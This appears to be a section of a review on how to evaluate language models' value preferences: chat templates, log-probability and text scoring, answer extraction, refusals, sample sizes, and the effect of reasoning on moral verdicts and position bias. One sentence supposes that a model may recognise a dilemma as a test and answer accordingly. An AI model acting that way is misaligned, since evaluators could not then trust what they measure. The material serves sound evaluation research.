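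Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, separated training from format. They took 120 pairs of base and chat-trained models from 23 families and had them predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of several rounds, such as whether to accept an offer in a negotiation. Each prompt ended with an unfinished data field for the decision, and the researchers read the probabilities of the permitted answers as the next token. For each pair and type of game, the model whose probabilities correlated better with the human decisions won. The researchers ran both models in both formats:

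| Base model's format | Chat-trained model's format | Wins for base models to wins for chat-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Template | 9.7 to 1 |
| Plain | Plain | 5.0 to 1 |
| Template | Template | 5.3 to 1 |

The base models stay well ahead when the formats match, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that this advantage lies in the models' weights and not in the prompt format. But format explains part of the lead in the first row, because the ratio falls by almost half in the other two. The second row differs from the first only in the chat-trained model's format, and the third only in the base model's. Both changes narrow the gap, which suggests that the template made both kinds of model worse at predicting people. This is uncertain, because the researchers excluded pairs that put too little probability on the permitted answers or predicted poorly, so the rows may not contain the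 same pairs.

Only the first row has results by family. In that row, base models won 17 to 0 among Llama models, 82 to 15 among Qwen models and 8 to 4 among DeepSeek models. The matched results combine all families and games, so they can't show whether the template affected some families more than others.

The type of item clearly mattered, at least with each model in its usual format. Chat-trained models predicted people better in the first round of a game, and they won 57 to 14 on single-round games. These simpler items look more like an ordinary questionnaire, but the matched comparisons used the longer games. The models were also predicting other people's choices, so a change in their accuracy doesn't show what they would choose themselves.

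*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) reports each model's result in both formats, but only for Qwen2.5. The test uses 5,120 pairs of responses from RewardBench, with one response in each pair marked as preferred. Li scored each response by the average log-probability per token that the model gave it. Agreement in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, and the margin is the average difference between the two scores.

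| Qwen2.5 model | Agreement, plain (%) | Agreement, template (%) | Margin, plain | Margin, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B base | 61.5 | 61.5 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5B chat-trained | 62.5 | 63.5 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 1.5B base | 66.5 | 66.8 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1.5B chat-trained | 67.2 | 68.3 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 3B base | 69.3 | 68.9 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 3B chat-trained | 72.3 | 77.2 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 7B base | 72.6 | 73.2 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
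| 7B chat-trained | 77.1 | 77.8 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The template nearly doubled the margins of the two larger chat-trained models. For the 7B model, a token of the preferred response was, on geometric average, about 1.4 times as probable as a token of the other response in plain text and about twice as probable with the template. The margins of the base models and the small chat-trained models grew much less. An evaluator who compares margins could therefore mistake the effect of a format change for stronger preferences.

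Li stresses that the ordering is stable, because the chat-trained model beats the base model of the same size in both formats. The ordering across sizes is less stable. The 3B chat-trained model and the 7B base model are practically tied on plain text, but the smaller model leads by four points with the template. The 3B chat-trained model's agreement rose by about 250 pairs overall, but more pairs may have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. These figures are totals from one model family, so they don't show whether the template affects the same items in other families.

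### Questions addressed to "you"

Preference items are often about what "you" would choose, and the chat template affects how a model talks about itself. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested eight small chat-trained models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families with and without their templates, along with their base versions. The models wrote open-ended replies to prompts such as a request to describe what was happening inside them. Claude Opus 4.8 checked each reply for disclaimers ("I'm just an AI") and claims of experience ("I feel").

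With the chat template, 53% of replies to questions about the model itself contained a disclaimer and 1% contained a claim of experience. Without it, the figures were 36% and 15%. Removing the template reduced disclaimers and increased claims of experience in all eight models. The base models disclaimed in 12% of replies, so training and the template each contribute to the disclaimers.

Maczan gives separate disclaimer rates for three of the models:

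| Model | Without template (%) | With template (%) | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 40 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52 | 75 | 23 |

The increase for Gemma is almost twice that for Qwen, but the 11-point gap between the two increases could easily be chance, because the main experiment collected only 100 replies per condition, ten to each of ten prompts. The models differ more in their rates than in how much the template changes those rates.

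The effect depended on the prompt. A separate score from 0 to 2 for how strongly a reply referred to the model rose from 1.27 to 1.90 on questions about the model, and from 0.61 to 1.58 on unusual prompts, such as one in which an alien asks the model what it is. On factual questions, such as how an engine works, the score stayed near zero in both formats. A template could therefore affect responses to "Which would you prefer?" and leave responses to "Which is fairer?" almost unchanged, even though both items are meant to measure the same trait.

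A disclaimer can also make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model picks the fair option 80% of the time when it makes a choice, but gives a disclaimer instead of choosing at the average rates Maczan found. If the evaluator counts each disclaimer as a failure to pick the fair option, the model scores 51% without the template and 38% with it. A prompt that demands a single letter would probably produce fewer disclaimers than these open questions, so the score may drop less.

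Maczan also looked for a mechanism in three models by averaging the internal activity behind replies with disclaimers and subtracting the average for replies without them. Adding this difference while a model wrote without its template raised the disclaimer rate to at least the level seen with the template. For Llama and Gemma, a random change of the same size had little effect. For Qwen, the random change lowered the rate by 25 points, more than the 10-point drop from subtracting the difference, so the explanation is less secure for that family.

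### Native or common format

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit argument for leaving templates out. In *LLM DNA*, they try to infer from models' replies which models descend from one another. They turned the replies of 305 models to 600 prompts into numerical profiles and trained a classifier to tell related pairs of models from unrelated ones. When chat-trained models answered without their templates, the classifier's accuracy rose from 91.9% to 93.0%, from 93.2% to 95.8% or from 93.4% to 94.5%, depending on the program that encoded the replies. Wu and colleagues infer that plain text makes comparisons between model families fairer when some models are base models, because every model then answers through the same interface.

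The gains are too small to support a strong conclusion. The test set had about 33 pairs, so one pair changes accuracy by about three percentage points, and accuracy varied by about five points between repetitions. Recognising a model's relatives is also a different aim from measuring its dispositions. A chat-trained model may resemble its base version more on plain text because some of what it learned in chat training doesn't show there. Testing on plain text would then make its ancestry easier to trace but hide part of what an evaluator of values wants to measure.

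Templates can also make model families look more alike. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked fourteen models to write a metaphor about time. With templates, most replies compared time to a river or a weaver, but without them the replies varied much more and included mirrors, architects and currency. If the same thing happens on value items, tests in plain text will show larger differences between families than users see. Some of the extra variety may also come from models that handle the unfamiliar format badly.

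Caillaut and colleagues argue for the opposite policy of testing a model in the form in which people will use it. This seems the better default for comparing chat-trained families, provided that the evaluator sets the same system prompt wherever the templates allow it. The result then describes the model together with its template, and a second run in plain text can show which answers depend on the format. The second run takes little computing for open models. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) ran 30 models with and without templates and needed about three and a half hours of computing for each condition. Proprietary chat models are harder to include because their developers' interfaces usually apply the template automatically and evaluators can't switch it off. For comparing a base model with its chat-trained version, the four-way design of Shapira and colleagues is more informative than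 any single format.

None of these toggle experiments had models from several families choose between values and reported the change for each item. They also switched the whole template at once, so they can't separate the effect of the markers from the effect of a default system prompt. An evaluator could measure the change for each item and separate these effects by giving each family the same dilemmas in four forms: plain text, plain text with the default system sentence, the template with an empty system prompt, and the template with the default. If Qwen and Mistral differed on a fairness item only when Qwen's default system sentence was present, that sentence would be the likely cause. Running every form in both option orders would also show whether a template changes a model's position preference, which these experiments didn't measure.

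## Scoring the same models by different routes

Two evaluators can send a model the same prompt, including the chat template, and still record different answers if one uses log-probability scoring and the other uses text scoring. Both methods work on open-weight models, but many proprietary models now return only text. An evaluator who uses probabilities wherever they are available will therefore score some model families by log-probability and others by text.

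### Which models still return probabilities

An evaluator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the raw score of every token in its vocabulary at every step. A proprietary model runs on the developer's servers, so the evaluator sees only what the programming interface (API) returns.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, a program for running evaluations on many developers' models. Inspect's documentation from late 2026 shows how limited access to log-probabilities has become. According to UK AISI's *Reasoning*, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards reason by default and reject requests for log-probabilities while they do. Some of them return the probabilities if the evaluator turns reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason and reject such requests at every effort level.

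UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model* lists the services from which Inspect can request log-probabilities. They include OpenAI, xAI's Grok and several programs for running open models, but not Anthropic or Google. The list covers only what Inspect supports, so a service missing from it may still offer log-probabilities through its API. Anthropic's absence is consistent with the experience of Buchanan and Foster, who could not get probabilities from Claude models.

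It is less clear whether Google's models return log-probabilities. In July 2025, Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* introduced them for Gemini models on its cloud service, Vertex AI. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, why the newer models didn't return them when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. A user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message to the same effect. Forum posts are weak evidence of a company's policy, so an evaluator should check with a test request before planning a study.

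Evaluators also have less control over the sampling temperature than before. UK AISI's *Model Providers* notes that Anthropic's API rejects any temperature setting from version 2026-10-21 onwards.

| Models | Log-probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on the evaluator's hardware | Yes | Adjustable |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off | Adjustable only with reasoning off |
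| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Not adjustable |
| Claude models | Not through Inspect | Not adjustable |

Even where an API returns probabilities, Inspect can request them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If a model is about to refuse, A and B may both fall outside those 20, and the evaluator knows only that each is less likely than the twentieth token. Scoring the full text of an option is harder because the evaluator has to put that text in the prompt and read the probability of each of its tokens, which Inspect supports only through vLLM, a program for running open models.

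When an OpenAI model rejects a request for probabilities, Inspect drops the request, logs a warning and runs the evaluation anyway. A scoring script that falls back on text whenever probabilities are missing could mix the two methods without the evaluator noticing. Turning reasoning off prevents the rejection for some OpenAI models, but the result describes them in a mode most users never see.

### The first token and the written answer

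Log-probability scoring usually uses the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply. If a model would have opened with "Sure", A and B may both have tiny probabilities at that point, but the evaluator will still record the more likely one as the answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two methods disagree in six chat-trained models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Google's Gemma 7B. In both studies the researchers told the models to give only a single letter, and a trained classifier then read the choice from each reply. On the MMLU exam questions, the results in the second study were:

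| Model | Questions on which the methods disagree (%) | Accuracy by first token (%) | Accuracy by written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |

Gemma ranked last when scored by first-token probabilities but beat both Llama models when scored by written answers. This was largely because Gemma tended to open its replies by repeating "Answer:", which made the answer letter the third token. The Llama models always began with a space, so their letter was the second token. Reading the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama made the probability-based answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written ones.

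For Llama 2 7B, the methods disagreed on about half of the questions, but accuracy differed by only eight points, because many disagreements were between two wrong answers or cancelled each other out. On trait items, each disagreement changes which value or opinion the evaluator records.

Wang, Ma and colleagues also tested 414 questions about public issues from American opinion surveys. Disagreement was 66.2% for Llama 2 7B but only 13.3% for the 70B version. When the prompt included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a strict instruction without an example. The model's written answers were more evenly spread.

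When the researchers shuffled the options of the opinion questions, written answers were more consistent than first-token answers in five of the six models. Some of that consistency may come from refusals, because a model that refuses a question in every order is consistent without expressing an opinion. But *Look at the Text* found the same advantage on exam questions, where refusals matter less. The advantage was large for Gemma and Llama 2 and absent for Mistral, whose first tokens already matched its written answers.

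Newer models can show the same problem. Verma (2026) scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on open models. The model got 77.2% right when it wrote its answer. When Verma applied the chat template and compared the letters' probabilities at the first position of the reply, accuracy fell to 21.1%, which is below chance. The gap between the two methods was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 points for Mistral 7B.

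Log-probability scoring can come close to the written result, as it did for Qwen3-14B (75.8%) with a plain prompt and five worked examples. It fails when the letter isn't where the evaluator looks for it, which depends on how each model family opens its replies. Verma did not establish why the gap was so much larger for Qwen. An evaluator who had checked the method only on Mistral would have had no warning of the problem.

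### Rules for extracting the choice

Text scoring needs a rule that turns a reply into a choice, and the rule can change the result even when the reply does not. Verma generated one set of answers from Qwen3-8B to 1,319 arithmetic problems and scored the same text in three ways:

| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.4 |
| Take the number after a set marker | 1,159 | 87.9 |
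| Search for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign near the end | 720 | 54.6 |

The third rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working. Arithmetic replies contain many numbers, so this result illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate how common it is for choice items. A reply to a dilemma can cause the same error, though, if it discusses option A at length before settling on B. Because all the replies came from one model, the experiment can't show whether the rules work differently for different model families.

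Nowak and colleagues asked 13 open models to end their replies with "the answer is" and the text of an option. Their main extraction rule took whatever followed the last "answer is". On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam benchmark with ten options per question, the rule matched over 95% of replies from each of ten models. It matched 92% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 84% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 73% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek built the last of these on a Qwen3 model, yet the rule matched 99% of replies from Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B. The failures, which Nowak and colleagues inspected by hand, were mainly formatting faults such as missing spaces.

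The effect on scores depends on how the evaluator handles replies that the main rule misses. Suppose two models both pick the fair option in 80% of their replies to two-option dilemmas, and the evaluator assigns unmatched replies to A or B at random. If the rule misses 2% of the first model's replies and 27% of the second's, the recorded shares of fair choices are about 79% and 72%. The seven-point difference comes entirely from formatting. Nowak and colleagues used a better fallback for most unmatched replies. They took the last sentence and found the option closest to it in meaning.

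A poor fallback can also favour particular answers. The standard scoring code for MMLU-Pro looks for the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone. Because "I" is also an English word, a reply that ends "I would protect the minority" may count as a vote for option I. A two-option version of this rule would sometimes count the article "A" at the start of a sentence as a choice of option A. Model families that write more in the first person, or begin more sentences with "A", would have more such errors.

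A trained classifier avoids these problems but may be more accurate for some model families than others. On replies to opinion questions, *My Answer is C* reports that string matching identified 55% of choices correctly, compared with 99% for a language model trained on 1,000 labelled replies. *Look at the Text* tested several classifiers trained on replies from Mistral and Llama 2 but not Gemma. A small one trained on replies to opinion questions identified exam answers correctly 97% of the time for Mistral, 96% for Llama 2 and 79% for Gemma. A larger one trained on exam replies scored at least 99% on all three. An evaluator should therefore check a classifier on a hand-labelled sample from every family, because a good average can hide poor accuracy on one of them.

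Careful extraction can remove most of these errors on current models. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used search patterns backed by a language model to extract an answer from 99.9% of replies by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems. People who manually checked 1,280 doubtful items agreed with the extracted result 98.7% of the time.

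Their study also shows that text-based scores can differ between a developer's API and its consumer chatbot. They sent the same prompts to both and scored the replies in the same way. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, though the gap varied between systems and between benchmarks, which included tests of social bias and sycophancy. Changing the API's system prompt, sampling and reasoning settings did not reliably close the gap. The researchers could match each chatbot only to the closest documented API model, so some of the gap may come from different versions of a model.

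### Refusals and other missing answers

Log-probability scoring produces an answer even for an item that the model would have refused. Text scoring produces none for a refused item, and model families differ in which items they refuse. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the opinion questions in *My Answer is C*. The 70B version refused fewer than 10%, and Mistral models generally refused less than Llama models. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B refused every question in the subject "moral scenarios", so text scoring would have produced no data on that subject.

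Evaluators often drop invalid responses and average the rest. Suppose a questionnaire has ten dilemmas. On six mild ones, two model families both pick the fair option 80% of the time. On four sensitive ones, both would pick it 30% of the time if they answered, but the second family refuses all four. Their scores then depend on how the evaluator treats refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Family that answers all ten (%) | Family that refuses four (%) |
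|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 60 | 80 |
| Count them as not picking the fair option | 60 | 48 |
| Count them as half | 60 | 68 |
| Compare only the six items that both answered | 80 | 80 |

The two families have the same preferences wherever both answer, but the first three treatments create a difference of between 8 and 20 points, and the direction of that difference also changes. Comparing only the items both families answer removes the difference, but it leaves out the sensitive dilemmas, which the evaluator may have written the questionnaire to study.

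Restricting the comparison to shared items doesn't help when a model refuses an item only some of the time. Suppose a model would pick the fair option half the time and aggregate benefit the other half, but refuses in 60% of the cases where it would have picked aggregate benefit. Out of 100 replies, the evaluator gets 50 for fairness, 20 for aggregate benefit and 30 refusals. Dropping the refusals raises the fair share from 50% to 71%. Statisticians call such answers "missing not at random", because the chance that an answer is missing depends on what it would have been. The evaluator can't detect this from the replies alone. They can only work out that if the model had answered every time, the fair share would be between 50% (if all the missing answers were for aggregate benefit) and 80% (if all were for fairness).

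Those bounds apply only if a model that refuses still favors one of the options. A model trained not to take sides may favor neither. In that case, its refusal is itself a disposition, and the evaluator should report it as a third outcome. Either way, publishing the refusal rate for each item and family lets readers see which differences depend on how the evaluator treats refusals.

Some missing answers result from the settings rather than the model's own reply. UK AISI notes that safety classifiers attached to Claude 5 models can decline a request. Inspect can then send the request to another Claude model, for example to Claude Opus 4.8 if Claude Fable 5 was being tested. The second model's answer is useful for finishing a task, but it doesn't measure Fable 5's values. Google lets the evaluator choose how readily its filters block content in categories such as hate speech, so the number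 of missing answers partly depends on that choice.

A low limit on reply length can also cause missing answers. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B got 93.2% of the arithmetic problems right with a limit of 1,024 tokens, but only 0.08% with a limit of eight, because every reply was cut off early. A choice item takes far fewer tokens to answer, but a model family that gives an explanation before naming an option will lose more answers to a tight limit than one that starts with the letter.

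An evaluator can prevent most invalid responses by forcing replies into a fixed format that allows only A or B. UK AISI lists this feature for OpenAI, Google, Mistral and two programs for open models, but not for Anthropic. If the evaluator uses it wherever possible, some model families must choose on sensitive items while Claude can still decline.

### How many replies a probability is worth

An evaluator with access to probabilities can read off in one request what others have to estimate by counting repeated replies. If the true chance of option A is p and the evaluator collects n independent replies, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of the time it will fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. This gives the number of replies needed for each item:

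| Margin of error (95%) | True share 50% | True share 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | 97 | 35 |
| ±5 percentage points | 385 | 139 |
| ±1 percentage point | 9,604 | 3,458 |

With 20 replies, a common number, the margin of error is about 22 points when the true share is 50%. Two models with identical preferences could easily differ by that much on one item.

With four replies to each of 100 items, the average over a questionnaire has a margin of error of at most about five points, but the estimate for any single item is very imprecise. Item bias has to be measured on each item separately, so detecting it takes far more data. Suppose one model picks the keyed option half the time, and item bias of half a logit raises another model's share to 62%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 250 replies to that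 item from each model. A bias of one logit requires about 65 from each. Testing many items at once would require even more replies per item to limit false alarms.

Strong position preferences make results look more precise, and a model that always answers A has no sampling error. If a model picks the keyed option 95% of the time when it comes first and 5% when it comes second, averaging 20 replies in each order gives a margin of error of about 7 points. The simple formula for 40 replies would give more than 15 points.

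Collecting more replies also can't correct for a model's sampling settings. A preference of one logit yields a share of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 84% at 0.6. Many evaluators also use top-p, which discards the least likely tokens. With a top-p of 0.95, an answer with a probability of 4% may never appear, however often the evaluator asks. Nowak and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for models whose developers recommended no settings. If an evaluator compares shares from such a run with unadjusted probabilities from another model, the first model's preferences will look stronger than they are.

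If a developer doesn't let evaluators set the temperature, they have to use the developer's setting. UK AISI's *Using Models* warns that a higher temperature doesn't make equivalent labels or orders equally likely, so evaluators have to vary the order of the options even when they can raise the temperature.

Probabilities aren't perfectly exact either. Verma found that changing the software component that computes attention between tokens altered the generated text on 39–55% of prompts. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so the evaluator needs repeated runs even with full access.

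Open-weight models allow a direct check on the text route. An evaluator can sample a few hundred replies to each item, extract the choices, and compare each option's share with its probability at the point where the model names its choice. A gap larger than sampling error would reveal a problem with the extraction rule, the missing answers or the sampling settings. But an evaluator can't use the gap for Llama or Qwen to correct results for Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because the studies of first tokens and extraction rules found that such gaps differ widely between models.

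## Paired runs with and without reasoning before the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers a choice item, the answer depends on that text as well as on the item. Some models reason by default, some have reasoning that can't be turned off, and others reason only on request, so a comparison across model families may mix answers given with and without reasoning. A paired run measures the effect of reasoning by giving one model the same items with and without it.

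Researchers turn on reasoning in two ways. In chain-of-thought prompting, they tell an ordinary model to think step by step or to explain itself before it chooses. With thinking mode, they switch on reasoning that the developer has trained into the model.

### How reasoning can change an answer

Take D04, the dilemma between fairness and aggregate benefit. Without reasoning, the model goes straight to a letter. With reasoning, it first writes some text r, and its chance of picking the keyed option is an average over all the texts it might write:

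P(keyed) = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r) × P(keyed | r).

Once a reasoning text r concludes in favour of one option, P(keyed | r) is close to 0 or 1. If 70% of the model's texts conclude in favour of fairness, the model picks the fair option about 70% of the time, but after any single text it gives one answer letter a probability near 1.

Reasoning can resolve a near-tie by bringing in a consideration that separates the options, so that position or label preferences have less influence. It can also lead the model to treat the dilemma as a problem with a right answer. A model that adds up the benefit to each person may choose the option with the larger total, even if it would otherwise have given fairness a lot of weight. The model may also recognise the dilemma as a test and answer accordingly. Or it may begin with the merits of option A because A comes first, then build the rest of its argument on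 them, which turns a slight preference for the first option into a firm choice.

A changed answer looks the same in all of these cases.

### Moral verdicts in five models

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, from trolley problems to predictive policing. Each model gave a binary verdict on every scenario three times with thinking off or at its lowest setting, and three times with it on. Madur then compared the majority verdicts.

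Overall agreement between the models hardly changed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it. But some models changed more of their verdicts than others:

| Model | Verdicts that changed (%) | Stated ethical theory changed (%) | Mean reasoning tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 9 | 33 |
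| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 10 | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 11 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 19 | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9 | 15 | 2,639 |

Reasoning could still affect Claude's and Gemini's values despite their low figures. Claude could use up to 1,024 reasoning tokens but used only 33 on average. Gemini's "off" condition was its minimal setting, which still allows a little reasoning. The amount of reasoning doesn't fully explain the differences between models, because Gemini used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer verdicts. Some changes may also be noise, since a model's three verdicts within a single setting disagreed on up to seven scenarios.

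Madur looked separately at the 21 scenarios on which the models disagreed when they answered without thinking. The five models form ten pairs, and with thinking, the average number of pairs in agreement rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.36. Madur calls the improvement suggestive because the test of paired counts (p = 0.026) would not be significant after a correction for the number of comparisons in the study.

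The result also calls for caution because these 21 scenarios were classed as disputed based on the models' disagreement in the first run. Some of that disagreement was probably chance, which tends to shrink in any second run, with or without thinking. The other 79 scenarios started with complete agreement and could only lose it, as four of them did. In total, the disputed scenarios gained about 27 agreeing pairs and the others lost 16. A second run without thinking would show how much of this shift occurs without it.

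The four scenarios that lost their unanimity are the most relevant to item bias. Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-5.5 each became the sole dissenter on a different one of these scenarios when it reasoned. Any one of these changes could be chance. If they are real, reasoning produces effects specific to one family on one item, which δ represents in the choice equation, and the overall agreement figure does not show them.

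Thinking also seemed to reduce the influence of irrelevant details. Madur presented ten scenarios in three versions that differed only in demographic details such as nationality or religion. With thinking, the number of scenarios in which the verdict depended on the version fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. With so few scenarios, these improvements are no stronger evidence than the slight opposite result for rewording, where Claude and DeepSeek each gave consistent verdicts on nine of ten pairs of paraphrases with thinking, down from all ten without it.

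### Whether reasoning makes preferences more coherent

A changed verdict could be more or less consistent with a model's other preferences. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 outcomes from the set compiled by Mazeika and colleagues. They built a series of seven versions around each outcome, from the least to the most desirable. They then paired each version with each of 30 fixed comparison outcomes, ten times in each order. If a model prefers the fourth version to a comparison outcome, it should also prefer the fifth. A series passes if the model chooses better versions at least as often as worse ones against a given comparison outcome.

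Six models completed the test both with and without reasoning. The last two columns give the share of series in which the choice rate followed the order of the versions to a statistically significant degree.

| Model | Passed, off (%) | Passed, on (%) | Significant trend, off (%) | Significant trend, on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
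| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Reasoning raised the pass rate in every model except GLM-4.5, and Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models are less incoherent when they have time to reason. However, a flat series also passes. A model that always answers A would choose every version exactly half the time across the two orders, so it would pass every series without having any preference. Significant trends became less common in all six models, so some of the higher pass rates may reflect flatter series, and a higher pass rate can't by itself establish more coherent values. A flat series can still be reasonable, because a model may have good reason to reject all seven versions in favour of a much better alternative.

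The reasoning runs also used a different prompt, which may explain part of the change in pass rates. The size of the change varied by subject, which matters for item bias. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species but only from 7% to 10% on outcomes about religion. An evaluator who estimated the effect of reasoning from one of these subjects would badly misjudge it on the other.

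### Explaining before or after the choice

Measuring how many answers reasoning changes requires knowing how many would change without it. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing this baseline. In the study, three open models played American survey respondents with a stated party and housing status, and said how strongly they would support an affordable-housing project near or far from home and how they would vote on it. Each model answered 90 matched sets of prompts in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by a choice.

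An explanation written after the choice can't affect it, but asking for one might. Disagreement between the first two formats is therefore mostly sampling noise. The last column gives the shift on a four-point scale, where a negative number means less support.

| Model | Agreement with direct choice, choice first (%) | Agreement with direct choice, explanation first (%) | Loss of agreement (points) | Mean shift, explanation first |
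|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4 | 79.4 | 17.0 | −0.16 |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4 | 70.3 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6 | 64.7 | 33.9 | −0.36 |

Answers differed from direct choices in 21% to 35% of cases when the explanation came first. Explaining first seems to account for nearly all of Gemma's differences, but most of Phi's were already present when the choice came first. Phi's changes also went in both directions almost equally often, so its average barely moved. Asking for the explanation first would lower Gemma's support by about 0.35 points relative to Phi's, with the same questions and respondent profiles.

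The explanations mentioned distance more often when they came before the choice, by 32 percentage points in Qwen, 34 in Phi and 14 in Gemma. This fits the idea that reasoning leads models to give more weight to whatever the item makes prominent. But Gemma had the smallest increase in mentions and the largest change in answers, so the increase in mentions doesn't explain the size of the effect.

Thinking mode made little difference in another survey simulation. In *SocioBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how particular people had answered an international social survey. Thinking mode raised accuracy by 0.51 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 0.89 points for Qwen3-32B, with both models at around 35%. These averages can hide changes in individual answers. Both experiments measure how well models imitate other people, and reasoning may affect a model's own stated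 preferences differently.

### Whether reasoning weakens a position preference

Studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces position preference. Buchanan and Foster repeated their portfolio choices with four small models, this time telling the models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table shows the estimated advantage of option A, which always came first, and how often a model would therefore pick A if both portfolios had the same utility.

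| Model | Advantage of A, direct (logits) | Advantage of A, with reasoning (logits) | Picks A at equal utility, direct (%) | Picks A at equal utility, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.17 | +2.63 | 54 | 93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | +0.38 | +1.52 | 59 | 82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.72 | +2.13 | 67 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.30 | −1.14 | 58 | 24 |

Reasoning strengthened the preference for A in three models and turned it into a preference for B in Qwen3-8B. The reversal may not be typical even of that model, whose preference also switches between A and B from one set of portfolio pairs to another. The estimates with reasoning were reported without standard errors.

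Part of the increase in the position term could reflect sharper choices, because reasoning also raised κ, the effect of one unit of utility on the log-odds, in all four models. Doubling all of a model's log-odds would double its position term without changing the balance between position and content. Dividing the position term by κ removes this effect and gives the favoured position's worth in units of utility. One unit is a percentage point of expected return before the penalty for risk. With reasoning, the favoured position's worth rose from 4.5 to 14.4 units in Llama, from 3.9 to 6.4 in Ministral, from 2.9 to 8.2 in Gemma and from 1.0 to 1.9 in Qwen, so position gained influence relative to content in all four models.

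Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with MMLU exam questions in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They put every correct answer at A, then B, then C, then D, and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. Adding "Let's think step by step" narrowed the gap in six of eight models, for example from 12.1 to 2.7 percentage points in Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 in DeepSeek-V4. The gap stayed at 3.6 points in GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 in DeepSeek-V3.2. When the prompt also contained five worked examples, reasoning widened GPT-5.2's gap from 2.2 to 8.1 points.

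Li and colleagues tested larger models than Buchanan and Foster did, but size can't explain the whole conflict because both experiments included Qwen3-8B. Prompted reasoning narrowed the model's gap on MMLU from 6.6 to 5.0 points but made its position preference on portfolios almost four times as strong. The difference between prompted and trained reasoning can't explain these opposite results either, since both come from prompts.

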